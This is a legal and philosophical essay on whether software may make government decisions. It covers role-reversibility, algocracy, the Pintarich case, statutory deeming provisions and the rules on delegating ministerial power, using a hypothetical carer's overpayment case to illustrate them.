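In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who judge others should be open to being judged themselves, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft, for example, is bound by the same law and could one day face a jury herself. They think this gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule, since citizens apply to one another a law that binds them all. Software can't stand trial, so it can't judge on these terms. They think the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their objection is one of principle, so it would apply even if machines produced better results by every measure.

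A judge need not be likely to end up in the position of the person being judged. A judge with no children can decide whether a mother keeps hers, and a rich judge can sentence a man for stealing food. It seems to matter only that the law would treat the judge the same way in the same circumstances. But a judge who will almost certainly never be in those circumstances may lack the humility that is supposed to distinguish human judges from machines.

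*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end could be restraint. People who are exempt from a rule may be tempted to apply it harshly to others, so it makes sense to bind human judges by the laws they enforce. Software with no interests of its own has no such temptation, so it may not need this safeguard.

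In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. Huq thinks mercy is a poor foundation for a right, because nobody is entitled to it.

Joan has no claim to a hardship waiver, though she can reasonably expect the agency to consider her for one. Software could compare her savings with the debt, and it might treat carers more evenly than a mixture of kind and unkind officials would. If it waived the £130, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would have to say that Joan had received the benefit of mercy without being shown any. She might be content with that, but a man asking a court for a lighter sentence may also hope that another person will see his situation and relent.

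### Rule by algorithm

Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, is about whole systems of government more than single decisions. In an algocracy, computer algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. The system may be fully automated or keep people in supervisory roles. Danaher modelled the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by the best informed, which is that other citizens could object to procedures whose reasons they couldn't follow, even if the best informed reached better results. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both. Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, however good the results.

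Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so books may end up next to kitchenware. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find their way around without the software's directions. Public institutions could become just as hard to understand. If a tax authority uses a complicated system to pick out likely evaders, Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than the system's purpose. They must be able to scrutinise and criticise the factors it relies on, though not every technical detail. Secrecy laws often prevent this, machine-learning models are hard to interpret, and programmers usually build new algorithms on top of old ones, so hardly anyone can follow the whole system.

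This argument does not favour human decision-makers as such. Joan's formula can run without human involvement, yet she could check it by hand, and voters could campaign to change the 50p. If an official signed off a risk score that nobody could interpret, both Joan and the official would be as lost as the warehouse worker.

Human institutions can also be hard to understand. Huq observes that a defendant with no legal training may find the criminal courts as baffling as an algorithm. Few taxpayers could explain how tax law determines their bill. But a taxpayer can hire someone who understands tax law, while there may be no expert who can explain a particular output of a machine-learning model.

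Danaher weighs legitimacy against the benefits of algorithms. Understaffed tax authorities could use them to collect more of the money that pays for public services, and careful design might make decisions less biased. Danaher therefore rejects outright resistance to such systems, but doubts that governments can keep the benefits without some loss of participation.

### A right to a better machine

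Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society. Huq thinks none of them supports a general right. To be meaningful, such a right would have to require human judgment after the machine has classified someone. People design every system and choose its training data, so a right to just some human involvement would be too easy to satisfy.

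An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman seeking federal housing assistance, and the error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. This well-known case seems to show why people need a human decision-maker, but Huq thinks we should ask whether the system was flawed, not whether it got her case wrong. Officials who review its decisions will make mistakes too, and the people who appeal may not be the ones with good grounds. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved. If they succeed, the appeals make the results less accurate.

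The same problem could affect the official who reopens files like Joan's. Suppose the agency that sends 200,000 notices a year, 6,000 of them wrong, gets complaints from 1,200 people whose notices were wrong and 3,000 whose notices were right. If officials correct nine in ten of the wrong notices and mistakenly change one in ten of the right ones, they remove 1,080 errors and add 300. If they mistakenly change four in ten of the right ones, they add 1,200 errors, more than they remove. So Huq's worry is real, but it depends on how well officials review cases. Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad, though demanding £650 too much from a carer could cost her a month's rent, while letting another off £130 that she owes costs the public £130.

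Huq proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision* instead. The system making the decision would not rely on flawed training data, and it would meet the usual performance standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. People could enforce the right in court, but the remedy would be to improve the system for everyone.

Huq does see some merit in the complaint that statistics ignore the individual. In an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the actual colour. The owner, who is out and knows only the odds, would believe the screen was blue whatever its colour. Such odds can support a prediction, but they are a worse basis for holding someone responsible for something in the past. By this reasoning, the agency could use a statistical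 profile to choose which carers to check, but before demanding £130 from Joan it needs her own payroll records, not just the fact that carers like her have usually been overpaid. Software can use such records too, and an official can rely on a stereotype, so the complaint is more about evidence than who decides.

Huq and Susienka also disagree less than they seem to. Huq would keep machines away from ethical or morally charged judgments, and from decisions where the state has no measurable proxy for what it needs to know. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle, and that relying too much on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. But Huq's limit depends on what the technology can do, so it could move as the technology improves, while Susienka's would not.

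### Empathy from someone who does not decide

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, separates human contact from human decisions. He thinks existing law can cope with widespread automation, which could make government more expert and more faithful to what legislatures ask of it, but he worries that automated government would be cold. He thinks a right to a human decision is the wrong remedy, because it would preserve all the flaws of human decision-making for the sake of empathy, which officials don't always show. He wants courts to consider a right to human *empathy* instead. When a decision seriously affects someone's life, the agency would have to offer a person who listens and helps, even if software made the decision.

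Automation could free up staff to do this. Coglianese cites an estimate that US federal employees spend only 2 per cent of their time, less than an hour a week, communicating with people outside their agencies. With less paperwork, immigration officers could spend more time with visa applicants, and benefits staff with carers.

Whether they would depends on budgets. An agency that automated the work of 100 caseworkers and kept 30 of them to talk to claimants would give Joan far more attention than she gets now, but it would save more money by keeping none. Sympathy also seems hollow from someone who can't change the letter, so the obvious person to offer it is an official who can reopen her file. Susienka would still object that explaining a decision kindly is different from bearing the burden of making it.

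### Public attitudes

People seem to care who decides. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, notes that some research has found a "human-AI fairness gap", meaning that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Acting on this preference can lead to worse results. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer.

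Psychologists call the preference for a human decision-maker over accurate software "algorithm aversion". It can come from moral unease or a wish to stay in control, but also from not knowing how well algorithms perform, or from forgiving a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

In a 2021 poll by IE University in Spain, however, over half of the Europeans polled supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. Susienka, who cites the poll, suspects that this support reflects social division and mistrust. Coglianese cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries in which 44 per cent called personalised government services a priority, but software might provide those just as well as staff could.

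These results provide little evidence about whether a correct automated decision wrongs anyone. If people stopped preferring human judges after learning that the software made fewer mistakes, their objection would be to inaccuracy, and Huq's well-calibrated machine would meet it. If they still preferred human judges, that would fit Susienka's argument better. Answers to a general question about AI judges or legislators don't show whether people would keep that preference.

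### Software that listens

Language models make it harder to keep empathy as the human part of the job. At midnight, Joan could tell one about her brother's worsening health, and it would ask sensible questions, explain the letter in plain words and sound concerned. She might even prefer it to a person. Huq mentions that some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

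This weakens Danaher's second premise. A citizen who can question a system in her own words may understand her case better than she would have after an hour on hold. But a fluent explanation may not describe how the system reached its result, and getting answers gives Joan no say over the rules. Huq's technical limit also looks less secure. A language model can discuss hardship and reach a defensible view of it, so anyone who wants to keep moral questions away from machines now needs a better reason than that machines can't handle them.

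The objection from role-reversibility is unaffected, because a language model can't stand trial either. Susienka's argument is also unaffected, and Susienka fears that people will be fooled by systems that only seem to recognise them. The main question is whether recognition requires somebody who understands what the decision means to Joan, or only words that fit her situation. I think it requires somebody who understands. A letter of condolence loses most of its value when the widow learns that nobody wrote it, however well it reads. But most people don't want sympathy from a tax office, and for many official decisions the right words and the right figure may be all they need.

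### Five cases

The three arguments apply very unevenly to actual decisions:

| Decision | Moral weight | Role-reversibility | Understanding and participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | No | In principle only | Only if the rule is obscure |
| Tax assessment | Rarely | Weakly | If the method is opaque |
| Removal of a child | Yes | Yes | If the method is opaque |
| Prison sentence | Yes | Yes | If the method is opaque |
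| Grant in the applicant's favour | No | No | Weakly |

A £35 parking fine doesn't need a person to bear its moral weight. Role-reversibility applies on its face, since a fine is a penalty and any official could get one, but an argument that ruled out automatic parking fines would be too broad. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's central case is the criminal jury trial. A tax assessment may involve far more money, but it usually has a correct answer and doesn't judge the taxpayer's character. Danaher's objection matters more here, particularly if an opaque model is used to choose whom to investigate.

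An automatic grant gives the applicant what she asked for, so it would be odd to say it degraded her. Danaher's argument comes closest to covering all five cases, but applying it to automatic grants is a stretch because it concerns the legitimacy of *coercive* decisions. Taxpayers still have an interest in knowing how the state spends their money, as do applicants whom the same system does not approve.

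Decisions to remove a child or send someone to prison are different because it is unclear what accuracy would mean. A model might correctly estimate that a child has a 30 per cent chance of serious harm at home, but no record shows whether 30 per cent is enough to take her from her mother, or how many years a robbery deserves. People can test only whether the software agrees with experienced judges, who often disagree with each other. The assumption that the software is accurate is therefore most plausible for fines and taxes, where the case for a human decision-maker is weakest.

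Courts and scholars have begun to set limits based on severity. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that an algorithmic risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes assessing data-driven rules by how far they consider the individual, how uncertain they are and how much harm they could do. A rule that is good enough for parking fines could easily fail that test if a court used it to decide whether to remove a child from their family.

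Joan owes £130, which she can afford, and her case is mostly arithmetic, so a correct letter and an official who will talk to her and reopen the file seem to be enough. If she owed £13,000 and could repay it only by selling the car she uses to take her brother to hospital, the arithmetic would be just as reliable. But there would also be a decision about whether to make her sell the car, and she could fairly insist that a person make it.

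## When a computer's output counts as a legal decision

Asking who should decide Joan's case assumes that the notice she receives is a legal decision. If the notice did not legally revise her award, she is still entitled to £80 a week and owes nothing, whether or not the calculation was correct. But she may also be unable to appeal, because tribunals generally hear appeals against decisions. She also could not safely rely on a favourable notice, such as one purporting to waive her debt.

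The question arises when a letter looks exactly like a decision but nobody at the agency had made up their mind to send it, and only rarely when an official has considered the file, written the letter and signed it.

### The letter nobody read

The best-known example is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had not filed his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and the request went to an officer authorised to use the office's statutory power to do so.

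The officer and Pintarich spoke by telephone in early December but understood their agreement differently. According to the officer's note, Pintarich would pay the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich recalled the officer telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

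The officer typed some details into one of hundreds of templates, and the system produced the letter and sent it from another location. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, which included "an estimated general interest charge", by 30 January 2015. The officer had not read the letter and could not explain in court how the wording about interest got into it. The system did not let officers change the text or the interest calculation, according to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*.

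Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him the money, and he paid on the last day. The office kept considering whether to cancel the interest, and in May 2015 it refused to cancel most of it and demanded another $344,604.90. In August it told him that the December letter had been "issued in error", and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel part of the interest. Pintarich asked the court to set aside the May 2016 decision. Both sides accepted that if the office had already cancelled the interest in December 2014, it had no power to decide the matter again. He lost before a single judge and then, by two to one, on appeal.

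All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the office would take $839,115.43 in full settlement of the tax and the interest. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington nevertheless held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. In their view, such a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had reached a conclusion only about when Pintarich should pay the tax. He had reached none about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he could not cancel more than $75,000.

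The majority took this test from *Semunigus*, a case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member signed a decision and gave it to the registry, and the applicant's adviser sent in new arguments later that day. Everyone agreed that the member had made up his mind, so the dispute was about whether the decision had become final. Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*, accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but did not think *Semunigus* made one essential.

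Kerr would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. The officer had been assigned the request, had authority to grant it, and deliberately used the office's system to send the letter. Kerr compared him to someone who dictates a letter and, without checking it, signs a copy that contains a mistake. An agency should not be able to renounce such a letter because what its officer thought differed from what he sent. Kerr added that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

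The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair, but thought the circumstances were unusual. Kerr doubted that they were, because Australian departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Huggins (2018) shares that doubt in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* and calls the High Court's October 2018 refusal to hear a further appeal a missed opportunity.

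The ruling has limited reach. The majority accepted that their test might not suit every legal question about decisions. A person had used the template, so the court did not have to rule on a system that runs by itself. The tax office also chose not to argue that its officer had made a decision, but an invalid one. Pintarich might have done better arguing contract or estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone going back on a statement another person has relied on. He raised both only after the judges mentioned them at the appeal hearing, and the court held that this was too late.

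### When an agency disowns its machine

Suppose that no statute allows Joan's agency to make decisions by computer, and that her notice goes out overnight without anyone opening her file.

On the majority's reasoning, the notice is not a decision because nobody reached a conclusion about Joan. An official once approved the formula for all carers, but that general conclusion is probably not enough. The trial judge in Pintarich's case said the officer needed to consider the particular request and the reasons given for it. Joan's award therefore continues at £80 and she owes nothing.

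This helps her less than it seems to. Her payment still drops on Monday. To reverse the cut on this ground, she has to find out that nobody considered her file, and the agency holds the records that would show it. She may also need judicial review, even though merits review would help her more. Even if she wins, an official can open the file the next day, reach the same wrong conclusion and send an identical letter that does count as a legal decision.

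On Kerr's reasoning, the notice probably is a decision, because the agency routinely sends such notices and anyone would take this one for a decision. Joan can appeal at once and have the figures corrected. But the same reasoning lets a machine that Parliament never authorised change her legal position by sending a convincing letter. She could still argue that the decision was invalid, since Kerr's test settles only whether a decision exists. Kerr also relied on the fact that an authorised officer had caused the letter in his case to go out, whereas nobody typed in Joan's details. His remarks about automated systems suggest that this difference would not have troubled him, but he did not have to decide the point.

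Now suppose the system uses the wrong template and sends Joan a notice that the agency has written off the whole £780. She spends her savings on a wheelchair ramp for her brother. Two months later the agency writes that no official considered hardship, so the waiver was never a decision and she must pay after all. The agency could do this under the majority's test but not under Kerr's, though it might have some other power to correct its mistake.

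The majority's test therefore favours the agency in practice, even though it looks neutral. The agency knows what its staff were thinking, so it can raise the missing mental process when a letter costs it money and keep quiet when a letter brings money in. Kerr's view is better where people have relied on what an agency sent them. Taxpayers as a whole should not lose $340,000 because of a stray sentence in a template, but the agency chose the template and could have had someone read the letter, whereas the recipient had no way to spot the error.

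A similar problem arose in British tax law, although the argument was more about authority than thought. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tribunal set aside a late-filing penalty because the statute gave an officer the power to impose it, but a computer had issued it. Parliament responded with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets the tax authority use a computer to do anything its officers may do under tax legislation. Parliament largely backdated the change.

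### Supplying a decision-maker by statute

Australia's parliament has often dealt with the problem in advance through *deeming provisions*, clauses that treat a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Huggins cites a count of 29 provisions for computer decisions in 2017. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) report 46 by 2024 in their submission to the Australian Senate, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*.

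The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the government's bills, treats such clauses as necessary. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires express authority from Parliament for a system that makes administrative decisions under legislation. The legislation must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. It usually does this by providing that the computer's decision "is taken to be made by" that person. The guidance also allows the nominee to be an agency with its own legal personality, which is in tension with the requirement for a natural person.

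#### Australia's Migration Act

Parliament added section 495A to the Migration Act 1958 in 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*. Subsection (1) allows the immigration minister to arrange for the use of computer programs, "under the Minister's control", for any purpose for which the minister may or must make a decision or exercise a power under specified parts of migration law. The section also treats any decision the program makes as the minister's own. The department relied on subsection (1) in the Immigration and Citizenship Portfolio's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), after a senator asked what authority it had to let a program invite skilled workers to apply for visas.

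The law treats the computer's output as the minister's decision, even if nobody has thought about the applicant. The minister must arrange for the programs to be used and keep them under control, but the provision does not define control or require anyone to look at individual cases.

Under section 495B, the minister may replace the program's decision with a new one if the program was not functioning correctly at the time and the new decision is more favourable to the applicant. The first condition could exclude many mistakes. If Joan's agency had a clause like this, its lawyers could say that the program had functioned correctly because it averaged everything in the payroll records, as its instructions required, and that the instructions were wrong. Joan would have to rely on an appeal instead.

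The gap may matter little for visas. Australia's Department of Home Affairs has used programs to help assess applications for over 20 years and lets them contribute to decisions to grant visas, but a human officer makes every refusal, according to The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*. That is the department's practice, however, and section 495A does not limit programs to favourable decisions.

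#### Britain's Social Security Act

Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, the British provision on computers, the computer itself may make the decision, so strictly speaking this is not a deeming provision. The decision still belongs to the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of benefits. An officer is responsible only for the computer's operation, and a contractor can take the officer's place where a contractor could have made the decision. Neither has to examine the claim.

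The result is an ordinary decision of the Secretary of State, so it can be corrected in the ordinary ways. Under sections 9 and 10 of the same Act, officials can revise a decision or replace it with a later one, on request or on their own initiative. Section 12 provides for appeals to a tribunal. An official could correct Joan's figures without showing that the computer had malfunctioned. The new decision could also be less favourable to her.

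#### Australia's disability scheme

The most ambitious recent example is a bill introduced in May 2026 that allowed the chief executive of the agency running Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) to arrange for computer programs to take administrative action, including "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, these cover exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly automated discretionary decisions.

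The bill listed some of the powers that programs could exercise and let the minister add others by regulation. For evaluative determinations, the minister only had to be satisfied that adding the power was "appropriate". The chief executive could replace a computer's action if it was not the "correct or preferable" one. This ground is much wider than a malfunction and would cover Joan's back pay. But the chief executive had to use the power personally and had no duty to consider anyone's request. If one participant in a hundred asked for a replacement each year, the chief executive would receive about 7,700 requests, or 31 every working day.

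Brennan and colleagues described the bill as it was introduced. The government amended it before Parliament passed it, so the enacted clauses may differ. The NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026) gives the date of passage as 19 August 2026. Automated action was due to begin seven days after the law was signed, according to People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026).

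### Is a fictional decision-maker good enough?

If a statute deems a computer's decision to be the minister's, the agency cannot easily disown it, so people can rely on visas and benefits that no official considered. Deeming also gives a court someone to make orders against. This matters particularly in Australia, where the constitution protects people's right to seek certain orders against "an officer of the Commonwealth". Miller notes in *A New 'Machinery of Government'?* that scholars have questioned whether that right might be affected when a machine decides. Deeming the decision to be a named official's makes this problem easier to avoid.

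Making a minister the formal decision-maker also has a political advantage. *The Future of Administrative Discretions*, a speech by the Federal Court judge Perry, cites the Australian lawyer John McMillan's view that a minister should often have this role because it ties the process to public and political accountability. British ministers have long answered for decisions that officials make in their name, under the *Carltona* principle, but in those cases a person considered the matter.

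A deeming provision might not have helped Pintarich, because such provisions cover decisions that a program makes under an official arrangement. The officer in his case used the program only to write a letter, and nobody had arranged for it to decide whether to cancel interest. Agencies could still disown such letters unless Parliament also legislated to cover them or the courts adopted Kerr's approach.

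The main objection to deeming is that it can attribute to an official a judgement that nobody made. This is harmless when the head of Joan's agency is deemed to have halved £60, because the result is £30 whether or not she thought about it. But for a hardship waiver, the statute requires someone to weigh Joan's circumstances, and deeming the head of the agency to have done so does not mean that anyone has. The NDIS bill went furthest, by letting a program form the "state of mind" that a power requires. German law avoids much of the difficulty by allowing fully automated administrative acts only where there is no discretion to exercise.

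The fiction also complicates judicial review, because courts often examine what the decision-maker took into account. Perry reports a growing number of Australian cases in which people argue that a minister cannot have lawfully considered their case because the minister spent so little time on so much material. Taken literally, that argument would invalidate every deemed decision, since the minister spent no time on any of them, but rejecting it entirely would remove a useful protection. The sensible course is for courts to examine which factors the program used, much as the English Court of Appeal examined the design of Universal Credit in *Johnson*. Courts can manage this for a written formula, but it is much harder for a learned model.

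Drafters also need to take care with appeals. Perry notes that decisions a minister makes *personally* are almost always excluded from merits review in Australia, so a clause that names the minister should make clear that it does not create a personal decision. The NDIS bill stated that the chief executive's power to replace a result did not limit other rights of review. But chief executives cannot review their own decisions, and Brennan and colleagues feared that participants would find it harder to get an internal review. OPC's guidance tells officials to work out in advance whether people can appeal against a substituted decision.

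Naming an official also does not ensure that the official is in charge. Section 101B of Australia's *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII) lets the minister arrange for computer programs to exercise the minister's powers, but puts those programs under the control of the department's secretary. A minister's name on a letter can hide a computer's involvement. iTnews reports that when Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decision-making, only four disclosed that they used it.

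Deeming therefore establishes whose decision it is, but under the accountability argument someone must also be able to change it. Section 2 of the British Act meets this requirement best because ordinary officials can correct any kind of error. Section 495B covers too few errors, and the NDIS bill left too many potential requests to one person.

A better clause would also give the named official a real duty to answer for. According to OPC's *Automated decision-making* (2025), legislation would usually require the person who arranges for a system's use to take reasonable steps to ensure that a person could validly have made its decisions, and to report on how it operates. The 2026 version of the guidance instead refers drafters to the Attorney-General's Department for the current requirements. That department is leading work on a general framework for automated decisions, and in September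 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). With a duty to take reasonable steps, a court hearing Joan's case could ask whether the head of the agency had checked that the program handled back pay lawfully before switching it on, instead of having to pretend that she had thought about Joan's back pay.

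## Whether an official may delegate legal power to software

A statute can include a clause authorising a computer to decide, but many statutes have no such clause and give a power only to a named official or minister. Delegation is the transfer of a legal power from its holder to another who may exercise it. Without a clause authorising a computer, whether the official or minister may delegate the power to software depends on general rules that judges developed for human delegates.

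The power to waive Joan's debt is a good test because it calls for judgment. Suppose the statute gives this power to the minister responsible for the benefits agency and does not mention computers. The agency buys a learned model from a contractor. The model uses each carer's bank records to score the risk that repayment would cause hardship, from 0 to 100. Without any official opening the files, the system waives debts that score 70 or more and refuses to waive the rest, including Joan's, which scores 64.

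### The minister's own hand

In English law, a person who receives a power from Parliament generally may not pass it on. According to *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025), the main reason is respect for Parliament's choice of who should decide. The rule also keeps responsibility with the person who has to answer to Parliament and the courts, and it lets the public know who that is.

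If courts applied the rule strictly, government could not function. In 1942 an official requisitioned a food factory under a wartime power. The owner, Carltona Ltd, objected that the office-holders named in the regulations had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection. Lord Greene said that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", and that officials normally carry them out under the minister's authority. Courts have since extended this *Carltona* principle to arm's-length agencies of government departments, and have applied similar reasoning to chief constables.

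Strictly speaking, *Carltona* does not involve delegation. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions and god-like technology* that the official acts as the minister's *alter ego*, so in law the minister has decided. Courts therefore don't ask how closely the minister supervised the decision, though they would ask about supervision if one public body had delegated a power to another.

The volume of decisions is a reason to extend the principle to software. No minister can consider 10,000 hardship requests, and the agency may not have enough caseworkers to do so either. But Lord Greene also relied on the minister's duty to answer for subordinates. A minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it would have to explain that choice to Parliament. In the deportation case *Oladehinde*, Lord Griffiths said the decision had to come from "a person of suitable seniority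 in the Home Office" for whom the Home Secretary accepted responsibility.

A model is not a person and has no seniority. That alone may not rule out delegation, since the judges were thinking of the only delegates then available, and seniority is partly a stand-in for competence, which an agency can test more thoroughly in a model than in a civil servant. The duty to answer is harder to transfer, since a minister can discipline a caseworker but not a model. Illingworth doubts that a minister could lawfully hand a decision to a machine without first being satisfied that its decisions were rationally explicable and demonstrably fair. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, goes further, arguing that public law by default attributes responsibility for a statutory power to a human who bears it politically and socially. Until automated systems satisfy existing doctrines,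 Bateman thinks lawyers should be sceptical that anyone can automate such powers. Lord Sales, writing outside court, has also warned against assuming that the approach to human delegates applies to automated systems.

The contractor's involvement is a further obstacle. Butler finds serious doubt about whether *Carltona* covers private firms, whose employees are not the minister's subordinates. If the agency's own staff had built the model, the minister could at least call them to answer for it.

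Some powers are too important even for senior civil servants to exercise. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the 1973 order detaining the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial was unlawful because the Secretary of State had not considered it personally. Daly notes in *Escape from Carltona?* that the court gave weight to the fact that the power could keep someone in custody indefinitely. Lord Kerr provisionally added that courts should consider the gravity of the consequences in every case, without presuming that *Carltona* applies. Illingworth objects that officials won't know in advance which decisions are grave enough. If Lord Kerr's view prevails, it will restrict software too, since a model could not make a decision reserved for a minister, though Joan's £130 debt is far from grave enough to be reserved.

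### Dictation and fettering

The agency might respond by putting a caseworker between the score and the letter. Two further rules then apply.

An official may not act under dictation, which means letting someone else determine a decision that the official has the power to make. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister had a policy of not releasing certain land for mineral extraction if the agriculture minister objected. The housing minister signed the refusal, but the court held that the policy had left him no real discretion. An instruction to refuse every waiver that a contractor's model scores below 70 would have the same defect, because the score would determine the outcome even if a caseworker signed the letter.

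Officials may still give great weight to someone else's view. In *New College London* (2013), foreign students needed a college to confirm their acceptance before they could get a visa. The Supreme Court held that the Home Secretary had not delegated immigration control to the colleges, because officials made the final decision and refused a significant number of students with confirmation. Butler sees a close parallel with software that makes recommendations. The agency could defend its model by showing that caseworkers sometimes depart from the score.

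The rule against fettering stops an official from closing off a discretion in advance. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the Board of Trade had refused investment grants for items costing less than £25, which excluded a company that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy because officials had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A cut-off of 70 is also a policy, so on this reasoning it is lawful if Joan can explain why her case is unusual to someone who can waive the debt, but not otherwise. However, *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* notes that courts have sometimes let human officials apply a policy almost automatically. The fettering objection is also weaker for a language-model agent that reads Joan's letter and can change the result than for a fixed cut-off.

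Butler criticises these rules for concentrating on the final decision and missing the choices that shape it. If a caseworker makes the final decision, courts will probably accept the arrangement, even if the contractor chose the model's training data and decided how many wrong refusals to tolerate. If the agency removes the caseworker, using the same model becomes legally doubtful, even if the minister personally approved all those choices. Those choices can matter more than any single decision. When exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades. The algorithm relied on each school's past results and lowered 39 per cent of the grades. Small classes, which were more common in fee-paying schools, were exempt.

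Administrative Law Matters' *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* explains that a statute can displace *Carltona* by requiring a minister to act personally. In *Davis* (2023), the immigration minister had such a power and had told officials to pass on only requests that showed unique or exceptional circumstances. The High Court of Australia held that officials had exceeded their authority by screening out the rest, because the statute reserved that judgment for the minister. Software that decided which requests a minister saw would raise the same problem.

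Butler finds a more promising approach in *Noon v Matthews*, an English case about illegal punting. The High Court held that the Conservators of the River Cam, who had the power to prosecute, could let their river manager decide whom to prosecute but had to set the prosecution policy themselves. In Joan's case, the minister or a senior official would have to define hardship and set the cut-off, and the model could then apply those choices. The court admitted that policy and operations are hard to separate, and higher courts have not reasoned this way. But the approach suits software well, because a minister without time to read 10,000 files could reasonably spend a morning on the five or six choices that determine how a model treats them.

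### Limits in American law

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. A statute may let an agency make binding rules if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has accepted principles as vague as the "public interest", and 1935 is the only year in which it struck down statutes for lacking one.

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that machine learning passes this test easily. A learning algorithm needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. The paper reasons that if "public interest" is clear enough, a precise and measurable goal must be too. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) adds that the need for mathematical precision could push Congress to write clearer statutes.

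The intelligible principle has to come from Congress. In *Whitman* (2001), the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot rescue an unlawfully broad statute by adopting limits of its own. A contractor's objective function could hardly rescue one either. For the hardship model, the function might be to match past caseworkers' decisions as often as possible. That is precise, but it leaves "hardship" meaning whatever those caseworkers took it to mean. In practice, the intelligible principle test would rarely stop an agency from using software, because a statute that refers to hardship already contains enough guidance for a human official, and the test doesn't require more for a program.

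Coglianese and Lehr think a more likely problem is that Congress gives a power to "the Secretary" and the Secretary hands it to a model. They compare this to relying on aides, which the law allows because the Secretary can override them. They also expected courts to defer to an agency's view that an ambiguous statute allowed machine learning. The Supreme Court ended such deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges will now decide for themselves whether a statute that gives a power to "the Secretary" lets a model exercise it.

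Delegation to private bodies faces stricter limits. *Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners fix working hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". But private bodies may assist an agency that keeps control. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned the charges that fund telephone and internet access for poor and rural Americans. A private non-profit company projects the costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those projections to set the rate that telecoms companies pay. The Court upheld the scheme because the company advised and the FCC decided. Under the FCC's regulations, though, a proposed rate counts as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

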